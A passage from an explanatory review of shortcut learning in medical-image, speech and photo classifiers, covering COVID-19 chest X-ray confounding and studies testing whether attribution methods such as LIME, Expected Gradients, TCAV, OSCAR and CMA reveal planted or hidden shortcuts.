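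The maps also did not lead the researchers to suspect confounding. The researchers knew that pneumonia rates differed between the hospitals, and they planned the hospital classifier after testing the pneumonia networks across hospitals. External testing, the hospital classifier and the experiment with unequal rates established the confounding, and the maps illustrated one visible part of it.

External testing can miss shortcuts that work at every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network can learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. Such a network might do well at a new hospital because doctors there use the same treatment, but miss patients in the emergency department who have not yet received a tube. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) give a similar warning about COVID-19 models in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*.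 But a chest tube, like a copyright tag, is compact and easy to recognize, so an attribution map has a reasonable chance of exposing this shortcut even when an external test does not.

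## COVID-19 chest X-ray models

In 2020, researchers published dozens of neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays very accurately. Zech and colleagues had already shown that a pneumonia network could gain accuracy by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from. The COVID-19 data made this kind of shortcut even easier, because the X-rays with and without the disease usually came from different sources.

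DeGrave and colleagues studied networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Their study appeared as a preprint in 2020 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021. They made attribution maps, trained other networks to turn COVID-negative X-rays into positive ones, and edited X-rays by hand. The hand edits directly tested the effect of the markers, which the pneumonia study had not done.

### Separate sources for positive and negative X-rays

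X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce early in the pandemic, so developers combined the few they could find with older collections. DeGrave and colleagues built Dataset I to imitate these combined datasets. Its negative images were the 112,120 NIH X-rays that Zech and colleagues had also used. Its positive images came from GitHub-COVID, a collection of 408 X-rays that volunteers and researchers had gathered from scientific papers' figures and from websites. About three quarters of the X-rays in GitHub-COVID showed COVID-19.

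The preprint calls this near worst-case confounding. In the worst case, all positive images come from one source and all negative images from another, so any systematic difference between the sources correlates perfectly with the diagnosis. On Dataset I, a rule that scored every GitHub-COVID image above every NIH image would have an AUC above 0.999. The equivalent rule for the pneumonia data had an AUC of 0.861.

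Such data also rule out some remedies. Zech and colleagues could choose patients so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, but this is impossible when one source has no positive cases. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a network to represent images from different sources in the same way. Here that would also remove the difference between patients with and without COVID-19.

Dataset II was meant to be a better case because both its parts came from the Valencia region of Spain and were published by the same research team. PadChest supplied 96,270 negative X-rays from one hospital, and BIMCV-COVID-19+ supplied 1,596 positive X-rays from several hospitals.

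### Accuracy on images from other hospitals

DeGrave and colleagues used DenseNet-121, the same architecture as the pneumonia study, again pretrained on ImageNet. They trained networks on each of two datasets and tested them on held-out images from the same dataset and on images from the other dataset. They report that the average AUC was lower on images from the other dataset, falling from 0.992 to 0.76 for one training set and from 0.995 to 0.70 for the other.

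The preprint describes the drop in AUC from 0.992 to 0.76 as losing half of the predictive performance. That is about right if performance is measured from 0.5, the AUC of guessing, because the margin over guessing fell from 0.492 to 0.26.

These figures are for the researchers' own networks. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that developers had published instructions for making their networks instead of the trained networks. Because training involves randomness, the same instructions can produce many different networks, so his team trained hundreds of variants of a representative design. Two simpler models, an older convolutional network called AlexNet and a logistic regression on features from an ImageNet network, had the same problem with external images.

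DeGrave and colleagues tested whether differences in the positive cases, rather than shortcuts, could explain the drop. X-rays in scientific papers are likely to show visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and a person can test positive with clear lungs. A network that had properly learned the visible signs would then miss some of the Spanish cases. The gap between internal and external accuracy remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19.

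### What the attribution maps highlighted

For their maps, DeGrave and colleagues used a method called Expected Gradients, which compares an image x with many baseline images x′. It gradually blends each baseline into x and records the gradient of the score along the way. The attribution of pixel i is

φ_i = the average of (x_i − x′_i) · ∂f/∂x_i, taken at x′ + α(x − x′),

where f is the network's output, α runs from 0 to 1, and the average is over all values of α and all baselines.

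In the earlier example, the score is the sum of two pixels, capped at 1, and the ordinary gradient can be zero at both. If both pixels are 1 and a single baseline has both at 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the blend and 0 for the second. Its average is 0.5, so each pixel gets half of the score, as it did with LRP.

The baselines were COVID-negative training images, so an attribution map shows how each part of an X-ray contributes to the difference between its score and the average score of those images. An empty corner can therefore be bright if the negative images usually have a marker there.

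The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, which could mean that the networks had learned real signs of the disease. But the maps also often highlighted laterality markers (left-or-right tokens), whose style differed between the sources. In images from GitHub-COVID, they highlighted arrows and other annotations, which appeared in no other source. For one positive X-ray, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and for another, the only bright area was the diaphragm.

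Radiologists do not routinely use the diaphragm, the outline of the heart or the edges of the image to assess COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues think these areas reflect differences in how patients were positioned and which side the X-ray was taken from. This is plausible, but the maps alone are not enough to confirm it.

### Networks that turn a negative X-ray into a positive one

DeGrave and colleagues used generative adversarial networks (GANs) to learn what a difference looked like as well as where it was. In a GAN, one network generates images while another learns to distinguish them from real ones, and each improves by training against the other. The version they used, CycleGAN, had two generators: G turned negative X-rays into positive-looking ones, and F did the reverse.

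A generator trained only to be convincing could ignore its input and produce any positive-looking X-ray. CycleGAN therefore also penalizes the difference between an original image x and the result of converting it and then converting it back:

‖F(G(x)) − x‖.

This encourages G to keep whatever it doesn't need to change, so comparing x with G(x) reveals what distinguishes the two groups.

The generators made both lungs more opaque when turning an image positive and clearer when turning it negative. This matches what radiologists look for, so the data did contain signs of the disease that a network could learn. The attribution maps alone could not establish this, because they did not show which features of the lungs mattered. However, the generators also often added or removed laterality markers and annotations, and they changed the brightness of the image borders.

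The GANs learned from the X-rays without using the COVID-19 classifiers, so these changes show how the sources differ but not what the classifiers relied on. DeGrave and colleagues therefore gave the altered images to the classifiers, which reliably assigned them to the new class. The researchers conclude that the GANs had altered most of the features the classifiers used. But changing a few influential features might have been enough to switch the predicted class, and since the lungs, markers and borders all changed together, this test can't separate their effects.

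### Swapping markers and moving shoulders

Researchers can change one feature at a time by editing X-rays by hand. DeGrave and colleagues swapped the laterality markers between a positive and a negative X-ray and recorded the change in the predicted log odds of COVID-19. (Log odds of 0 mean a probability of 50%, and higher values mean a higher probability.) They also moved the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images.

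| Edit | Log odds before | Log odds after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive image given the negative image's marker | 10.00 | 4.37 | 98.7% |
| Negative image given the positive image's marker | −13.86 | −0.01 | 49.8% |
| Negative image with shoulders moved up | −11.24 | −4.77 | 0.8% |

Changing the marker on the negative X-ray raised the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to nearly 50%. But the positive X-ray remained clearly positive with the wrong marker, and editing the shoulders did not change the diagnosis either. No single edit accounted for the whole decision, which is consistent with the several bright areas in the attribution maps.

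Swapping any part of an image might change a network's score, so the researchers also made 1,000 random swaps of the same size for each comparison. None of the random swaps lowered the positive image's score as much as swapping the marker did. For the negative image, the p-value of 0.005 implies that four of the 1,000 random swaps raised the score by more than the marker did. The p-value for the shoulders was the same. These tests show that the marker and shoulders had unusually large effects in particular images, but not how often they mattered across the dataset.

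The choice of what to edit depended on the other evidence. The maps had highlighted the markers and shoulders, and the GANs had altered the markers. Brightness along the border or a slight difference in processing would be much harder to edit by hand without changing something else.

### Whether better-matched data solved the problem

Networks trained on Dataset II also did very well on held-out images and poorly on images from the other dataset, so taking both groups from one region did not solve the problem. Dataset II still had a separate source for each diagnosis, and these came from different periods and different sets of hospitals. They also differed in the direction of the X-rays. In the standard view, the rays pass from back to front, but staff use the anteroposterior view, from front to back, for patients who are too ill to get into position. This view made up 58.1% of the images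 in the positive source and 4.7% in the negative one.

In Physics World, DeGrave and his co-author Janizek recommended a better test, in which each hospital contributes both positive and negative X-rays. Janizek told the magazine that changing the data had a large effect on performance, while changing the network's design had little.

External testing might not expose every shortcut in these networks. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognize the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray, and these networks had AUCs of about 0.95 or higher even on images from the other dataset. A COVID-19 network could therefore use such cues at a new hospital too, so they conclude that only a minority of their COVID-19 networks' performance came from genuine signs of the disease.

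That estimate is less secure than the rest of the study. The COVID-19 networks could have used sex or the direction of the X-ray beam, but nobody tested whether they did. Beam direction would not have helped across these two datasets, because the anteroposterior view was less common in the positive source (26%) than in the negative one (40%) in Dataset I, but not in Dataset II. Shoulder position is a better candidate for a shortcut that works in both datasets, since moving the shoulders changed the score and their position differed in a similar way in both.

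### Clinical use

These networks probably had little effect on patients, at least in the first year or so. In a news report from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), DeGrave said it was "safe to assume that clinical use of these models is rare or nonexistent", although complete information was unavailable. Doctors mostly diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test, and he thought hospitals would be reluctant to use a relatively untested system for fear of liability. Several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, one of the best-known networks, but it was unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

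### Ten published designs on data from British hospitals

Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) later tested ten of the published designs, including COVID-Net, more fairly in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*. They retrained the networks on 20,515 X-rays from British hospitals, 8,337 of which were positive. They then tested them on held-out images from the same database, on images from Leeds, which they had excluded from training, and on images from Granada in Spain.

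| Test images | Number | AUC, range of ten designs | AUC, COVID-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out British images | 824 | 0.63–0.75 | 0.70 |
| Leeds | 11,204 | 0.65–0.78 | 0.72 |
| Granada | 852 | 0.59–0.71 | 0.63 |

Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90. With the new training data, even the held-out scores were much lower, and the networks did about as well in Leeds as on the held-out images, as one would expect if the original scores had depended on recognizing the source. But the task was also harder. Harkness and colleagues counted an X-ray as positive if the patient had a positive laboratory test between 14 days before it and 28 days after. Some of the positive X-rays would therefore have shown no sign of the disease.

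The lower scores in Granada are also hard to interpret because that hospital allowed only 24 hours between the test and the X-ray. The best design missed about 94% of the Granada cases that radiologists had graded as mild and 33% of the severe ones.

Training on data from many hospitals did not remove every shortcut. In the training data, 83% of the positive X-rays used the anteroposterior view, compared with 65% of the negative ones. The best design produced more false positives on X-rays with this view. Its attribution maps highlighted the lower lungs and the edges of the heart, whose appearance depends on the view. Finer maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes and written annotations.

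### Hiding the lungs, or everything except the lungs

*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) cites an experiment in which hiding the lungs did not affect the performance of certain COVID-19 networks that had been pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The rest of the image must therefore have contained enough information for the networks to score as well as before. This result would be expected if the networks relied on features outside the lungs, but it does not prove that they ignored the lungs when they were visible, since both parts of the image could have provided the same information.

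The opposite approach is to remove everything except the lungs. Teixeira, Pereira and colleagues (2021) did this with 2,678 X-rays from eight sources in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. The F1 score combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect classifier scores 1. Their best F1 score for COVID-19 was 0.94 with full images and 0.83 with only the lungs.

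Attribution maps averaged over the test images suggest one reason for the difference. Networks given full images often relied on the upper corners, where many X-rays carry printed text such as "AP Portable", a clue that the patient was too ill to stand. The maps highlighted the lungs when only the lungs were visible.

That is not very reassuring, because there was little outside the lungs left to highlight. Teixeira and colleagues also trained networks to identify the source of each X-ray. These networks had an F1 score of 0.93 with full images and 0.78 with only the lungs, so a network whose map lies entirely within the lungs could still be recognizing the source.

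Harkness and colleagues cropped the X-rays to a rectangle around the lungs and retrained their three best designs. The retrained models did slightly worse on X-rays from Leeds, and two of them did slightly better on X-rays from Granada. They suggest that cropping had removed annotations the networks used as shortcuts. But tubes, wires and signs of general health such as bone density remained inside the rectangle, and the attribution maps still highlighted them.

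### Diagnoses from silence

Speech recordings can contain similar shortcuts. Researchers have proposed diagnosing several diseases from a person's voice. An earlier study detected Alzheimer's disease with almost 100% accuracy using only the silent parts of recordings in the Pitt corpus.

Jouaiti and Ma looked for the same effect in five other collections. They used software to find the parts without speech, joined them, and trained a classifier on the result. No speaker was in both the training and test sets. Everyone in UCLASS stuttered, so for that collection the classifier had to identify where the recording took place. The table gives weighted F1 scores for one of the three sets of audio features they tried. A weighted F1 score is the average of the F1 scores for each class, weighted by class size.

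| Collection | Task | Full recording | Parts without speech | Parts without speech, after noise removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (impaired speech) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| DAIC-WoZ | Depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The clearest results are for TORGO and UCLASS, where the classifier did slightly better without speech. Removing noise then lowered both scores considerably, which suggests that background noise provided much of the information. The Neurovoz team recorded everyone with the same equipment in the same conditions, and the classifier did worse on those recordings without speech. With another set of features, though, it did almost equally well with and without speech.

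The other results need more caution. About three quarters of the people in DAIC-WoZ were not depressed, so a classifier that called nobody depressed would have a weighted F1 score of about 0.66. The score of 0.74, with or without speech, is not much better. TORGO has only 15 speakers and MDVR-KCL only 37, so their test sets have about three and seven speakers. Parts without speech may also include breathing, which a disease can affect. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that they did not identify the cues or show that confounding explained all of the performance.

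Jouaiti and Ma did use an attribution method on TORGO. They calculated Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features by averaging what each adds in different combinations with the others. Loudness ranked highest, and it was a plausible shortcut because it can depend on how far away the microphone is. Jouaiti and Ma adjusted all the recordings to the same overall loudness and retrained the classifier. It scored 0.83 on full recordings, up from 0.82, and 0.92 on the parts without speech, up from 0.90. Other features now ranked highest for full recordings. The original classifier may well have relied on loudness, but the retrained one could still classify the parts without speech after that cue was removed.

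## Wolves in snow and other planted shortcuts

Researchers can measure how many shortcuts an attribution method misses by planting shortcuts in the training data, confirming that the model learned them, and checking whether the method exposes them. They cannot tell this from the shortcuts they happen to find in finished models.

### Huskies, wolves and LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They hand-picked the 20 training pictures so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. Its inputs came from an early layer of Inception, an image-recognition network from Google.

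On 60 further pictures, the classifier labelled the animal "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise. The animal's colour, position and pose made no difference. Ribeiro and colleagues had made the classifier bad on purpose, to test whether people would notice what was wrong with it.

They explained its answers with a new attribution method called LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies of the image, greys out a random selection of patches in each, and records the classifier's output f(z) for every copy. Here z is a list with a 1 for each visible patch and a 0 for each grey one. Finally, LIME looks for a weighted sum of the patches,

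g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w_nz_n,

that comes close to the classifier's outputs. It chooses the weights to minimize

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²),

where D is the distance between the copy and the original image, and σ sets how quickly a copy's influence falls with distance. Only a limited number of patches may have a weight other than zero. The explanation shows the patches with positive weights and greys out the rest.

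Suppose an image contains two patches of snow, and the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 for "wolf" if either is visible and 0 if neither is. If all four possible copies count equally, the best weight for each patch is 0.6. LIME correctly marks both patches, although greying out only one would not change the classifier's output. The weights are only an approximation, since they add up to 1.2 for the full image, where the true output is 0.9.

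LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, and it makes much larger changes to the image than the tiny ones a gradient describes. But it can only find cues that are confined to particular patches. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of patches can explain that model, because the tone is the same in all of them.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning first saw ten pictures with the husky classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct, but the classifier had called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions again. Three evaluators judged whether each student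 had mentioned snow or the background.

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The explanations probably helped a good deal, but the study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without them, so a second look may account for part of the change. Nearly half the students had thought of snow without the explanations, after seeing ten pictures that included two revealing mistakes.

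Ribeiro and colleagues also describe a shortcut that nobody had planted. A classifier distinguished newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94.0% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts were in the atheism class.

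The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such words. It did worse than the first on held-out posts, scoring 88.6%, but better on web pages about the two subjects, scoring 69.0% compared with the first classifier's 57.3%. People recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts, were good at picking the better classifier when shown explanations of both. But they had two models to compare, and words are easier to judge than patches of an image.

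Image classifiers also rely on backgrounds when nobody has deliberately trained them to. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) separated objects from their backgrounds and recombined them. With the most misleading backgrounds they could find, a classifier got up to 87.5% of the images wrong even though it could recognize the objects in them. This is a worst case, not an estimate of how often backgrounds cause mistakes in practice. More accurate classifiers tended to depend less on the background.

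### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

An attribution map can outline the objects in a picture convincingly and still reveal little about what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested how much such maps depend on the model by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and making the maps again. Plain gradient maps changed, as they should. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it passes the gradient down through the network, barely changed when the researchers randomized the upper layers.

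In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then asked whether explanations can reveal a shortcut that the user doesn't already suspect. Their models had to sort hand X-rays into five age groups, knee X-rays into five grades of arthritis, and dog photographs into ten breeds. In each dataset, they linked one class to a planted feature, which was a small hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background.

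To confirm that each model had learned its shortcut, the researchers added the feature to images that the model had not assigned to the linked class. They counted the model as relying on the shortcut if it then assigned more than 85% of these images to that class. They also trained normal models, which did so for less than 10% of the images for every feature and class. This is the same kind of test as pasting the copyright tag onto the picture of a sports car, but on many images instead of one.

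The study covered four attribution methods: the plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the image (50 in this study). Integrated Gradients works like the Expected Gradients method from the COVID-19 study but blends the image with a single baseline, here a black image.

Adebayo and colleagues compared maps using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look. They treat values from 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the results for the hospital tag in hand X-rays.

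| Comparison | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal model's map of a tagged image, with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| The two models' maps of a tagged image | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| The two models' maps of an untagged image | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

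The first row shows that all four methods marked the tag when the image contained it and the model relied on it. Guided Backpropagation scored highest, despite having failed the sanity check. In the second row, the maps also resembled the tag when the model did not use it, and Guided Backpropagation again scored highest, so its first-row score is probably not a strong reason to prefer it.

For the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps resembled the tag more closely (similarity 0.76) than did those of the model that relied on the tag (0.71). Some of the similarity may come from areas that are dark in both maps, but a user who saw a bright tag in the normal model's map could easily and wrongly conclude that the model used a shortcut.

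The last row covers images without the tag. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether the shortcut would leave a trace in maps of these images, and they conclude that it does not. Their results are less clear, since by their own scale three of the four methods produced only weakly similar maps for the two models. But a user with only one model would have no second map for comparison, and a difference between the two maps would not point to a tag.

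This condition is also stricter than the one researchers faced when studying the horse photographs. About a fifth of those pictures carried the copyright tag, so anyone who made enough maps would come across it, whereas a user whose images never contain the cue has to infer it from its absence.

The results for the stripes were similar to those for the tag. But none of the four methods reliably indicated that a model relied on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew what to look for. Blur, like the sepia tone in LIME's example, is a property of a large area rather than an object that a map could single out.

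Adebayo and colleagues tested two other kinds of explanation. One was TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), in which the user supplies example images of a concept, such as "wrist" or "hospital tag". TCAV trains a linear classifier to recognize the concept from the model's internal activity, then measures how much the score for a class changes when that activity moves in the concept's direction.

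TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, and it raised few false alarms. It did not detect the blur. When the researchers supplied only medical concepts, such as particular finger joints, the statistical test found no difference between the normal and the shortcut models, so the user must name the shortcut before TCAV can detect it.

The other kind ranks the training images by their estimated influence on the model's answer for a test image. When the test image contained the planted feature, more of the top-ranked training images contained it too. This held for all three features, including the blur. But the user has to pick a test image with the feature and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

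### Ratings from 200 users

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help in practice by asking 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told only one of two groups about possible shortcuts. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or only the model's predictions. They rated the model from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and the table shows the median ratings.

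| Explanation | Normal model, users not told | Shortcut model, users not told | Normal model, users told | Shortcut model, users told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only the group that had been told about possible shortcuts and shown TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. The explanations may still have had some effect on other users. Among users who had not been told, those with SmoothGrad or TCAV gave the shortcut model a 3 and the normal one a 4, while those with only the predictions gave both a 4. But 3 is the middle of the scale and is unlikely to stop a release. A one-point gap is also weak evidence, because users who knew about possible shortcuts but saw only predictions rated the shortcut model one point higher than the normal one.

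The graduate students in the husky study did much better, perhaps because their task was easier. They had seen the classifier make two mistakes that suggested it was relying on snow, and the researchers had asked them how it distinguished the animals. Naming a likely cue is also a different task from deciding whether to recommend a model.

Not everyone accepts that explanations fail on unknown shortcuts. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to evaluate explanations, intended to make all types comparable. It concludes that some may be effective.

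### Features that matter to the model but not to the label

A bright patch in an attribution map need not be related to the label, though people often assume it is. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model may use a feature unrelated to the label to remove noise from another feature that is related to it. Statisticians call the unrelated feature a suppressor.

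Suppose pixel A records the brightness of an animal plus any glare from the camera's flash, and pixel B records only the glare. The animal's brightness is 1 for dogs and 0 for cats, and glare is equally common in photos of both. The best score for "dog" is A − B because subtracting B removes the glare. For a dog photographed with a glare of 5, A is 6 and B is 5, so the score is 1. LRP assigns a relevance of 6 to A and −5 to B. This makes B look almost as important as A, although B's value alone can't distinguish dogs from cats.

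The attribution is correct about the model in this example, because changing B would change the score. But B is not a shortcut. The model uses it to correct for glare and would be less accurate without it. An attribution map doesn't distinguish this case from a real shortcut, since either can produce a bright pixel outside the object.

Clark and colleagues also tested whether attribution scores depend on what the model has learned about a feature. They made three versions of a dataset of 4,800 cat pictures and 4,800 dog pictures. In the confounded version, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the balanced version, it appeared on half of each. The third version had no watermarks.

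Networks trained on the confounded pictures used the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on similarly confounded test pictures but fell to 0.79 on balanced ones and 0.86 on pictures without watermarks. Networks trained on balanced pictures scored about 0.89 on all three test sets.

The researchers then divided the average importance of pixels in the watermarked area by the average across the whole image. They did this for five attribution methods, including two variants of LRP with the settings from the horse study. If attribution maps reveal shortcuts, this ratio should be much higher for the confounded networks than for the balanced ones.

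The ratio was around 2 when the test picture had a watermark and around 1 when it did not, whichever pictures the network had trained on. The presence of the watermark explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether the network had trained on confounded or balanced pictures explained only 2% to 3%. On average, the maps assigned the watermark slightly more importance for confounded networks than for balanced ones, but the difference was too small to help someone looking at a single map. They assigned it the most importance for networks trained without any watermarks.

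Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mainly reflect how much a feature stands out in the picture. This can happen, for example, when a model computes its score as a weighted sum of pixel values. If a bright pixel (1.0) and a dark pixel (0.1) both have a weight of 0.5, they contribute 0.5 and 0.05 to the score, so the bright pixel seems ten times as important.

Now suppose we store the same picture with reversed brightness values, so that the pixels have the values 0 and 0.9. To compute the same output, the model needs weights of −0.5 and a different constant. The contributions become 0 and −0.45, so the dark pixel now seems more important, even though the picture and the model's decisions are the same.

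The researchers reversed the brightness values in their own experiment and retrained the networks. Three of the five methods then gave the watermarked area less importance with the watermark than without it, though one of them did so only for networks whose training images included watermarks. Another of the three was a variant of LRP, but the LRP variant that Lapuschkin and colleagues had used for their neural network, which handles positive and negative contributions separately, still gave the area more importance with the watermark.

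These results cast serious doubt on treating a bright patch as proof of a shortcut. However, the watermark may have affected even the networks for which it carried no information about the label. For those trained without watermarks, AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced test pictures, so some of the importance their maps gave the watermark may have been real. Clark and colleagues also dropped the signs of the scores, which might have shown that the watermark counted towards "dog" in the confounded networks and had no consistent direction in the others.

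They suggest that earlier successes, including the horse photographs, should be re-examined. The tag's salience alone does not easily explain the horse case, because only the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the tag, although the two models' maps came from somewhat different calculations. More importantly, the results of cutting out the tag or pasting it in do not depend on the maps being accurate.

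### Opposite behaviour with the same score

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) give a mathematical objection in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorems cover attribution methods with two properties. First, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, or its average output over several baselines. Second, when a model is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in those two models. Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients and Shapley values have both properties.

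The theorems show that, for flexible models such as neural networks, scores like these can be no better than random guessing at telling how the output responds when a feature changes. One feature is enough to see the problem. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 1, and compare two models:

f(x) = x

g(x) = 2x up to x = 0.75, and 3 − 2x after that.

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Since there is only one feature, it must receive the whole difference, so its score is 1 in both models. But if x rises from 1 to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.8. The score therefore doesn't show whether increasing the feature would raise or lower the output.

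The same score does correctly predict the effect of returning the feature to its baseline, because both outputs fall by exactly 1. Even that prediction can fail with several features. For example, if the output is 1 whenever at least one of two tags is present, and both are present, each tag has a Shapley value of 0.5, but removing one leaves the output at 1.

This result shows only what can happen, and a trained network may not behave as awkwardly as g. The theorems also don't cover the plain gradient, whose values don't add up in this way. In the example, the gradient at x = 1 is 1 for f and −2 for g, so it distinguishes them for small changes. But as discussed earlier, the gradient can be zero for a feature whose removal would change the output.

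Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about the model, then running it on inputs altered to answer that question. This amounts to an intervention test, so someone must first suspect a particular feature.

### Statistical tests on whole datasets

Newer methods compare maps across many images or models instead of inspecting them one at a time. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, which tests whether a model relies on an attribute of the people in its images, such as their sex. It can work even when a human cannot see the attribute, as is usually true of sex in a brain scan.

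OSCAR uses three models: the model under test, a baseline trained on the same task with data in which the attribute doesn't predict the label, and a model trained to predict the attribute itself. It makes attribution maps for all three, divides each map into regions, and ranks the regions by importance. It then combines the rankings over the whole test set, typically by taking each region's median rank. If the model under test uses the attribute, its ranking should resemble the attribute model's ranking more than the baseline's ranking can explain.

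A partial correlation measures this. Write r_TA for the correlation between the tested model's ranking and the attribute model's, r_TB for the tested model and the baseline, and r_AB for the attribute model and the baseline. The usual formula is

(r_TA − r_TB · r_AB) / √((1 − r_TB²)(1 − r_AB²)).

With invented values of r_TA = 0.8, r_TB = 0.6 and r_AB = 0.5, the result is about 0.72. If r_TA were only 0.3, the result would be 0, because the two rankings would be no more alike than expected from their similarity to the baseline.

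This comparison partly answers the objection about salience. If all three models' maps highlight a region simply because it is bright, the partial correlation will discount that overlap by controlling for the baseline's map. But two models can use the same region for different reasons. The lower part of a chest X-ray may contain evidence of both fluid around the lungs and the patient's sex, so a high correlation is still only grounds for suspicion.

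Achara and colleagues tested OSCAR on photographs of faces, chest X-rays and brain scans. They report that its correlations changed with the strength of the association between the attribute and the label in the training data, and that the method could distinguish concentrated cues from diffuse ones. Users don't need to know where the shortcut is or what it looks like, but they do need a named attribute, labels for that attribute, and enough data to train a balanced baseline. For the horse photographs, somebody would have had to label every picture as tagged or untagged before OSCAR could test for the tag.

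### Searching for unusual predictions

*Which Modality Decides?* (Hasić, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), a method for models that classify an image together with a text, such as an X-ray and a radiologist's report. CMA uses generative models to look for small edits to the image and text that change the prediction, then measures how much the image and the text each contributed. The user does not have to name a suspected shortcut.

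To do this, CMA scores four combinations of the original and edited parts. Suppose the model's score for its original prediction is −2 with both parts edited, 3 with only the image restored, −1 with only the text restored, and 5 with both restored. Restoring the image alone adds 5 and restoring the text alone adds 1, but restoring both adds 7, so the remaining 1 comes from their interaction. CMA compares these three numbers with those for a reference set of other inputs and flags the most unusual cases, and the user can see from the edits what to examine.

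The researchers planted three shortcuts. Two were in a dataset that paired handwritten digits with short text records. A small marker in the corner of the image indicated the digit 0 in 2% of the inputs, and a line of text revealed the label in another 2%. The third was a hospital marker that indicated an abnormal result and appeared on 6% of a set of chest X-rays. For the tests, they kept only cases in which the model followed the shortcut despite contradictory evidence.

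| Planted shortcut | Cases flagged (%) | Shortcut-free inputs wrongly flagged (%) | Overlap between edit and shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner marker on digit | 100 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Line of text with digit | 73.8 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Hospital marker on X-ray | 100 | 0 | 0.84 |

The overlap is the area shared by the edited region and the planted shortcut, divided by the total area they cover. Multiplying the gradient by the input, an ordinary attribution method, gave an overlap of 0.00 for both image shortcuts. CMA's edits also serve as intervention tests. For example, removing the corner marker from a picture of a 7 changed the model's answer from 0 to 7.

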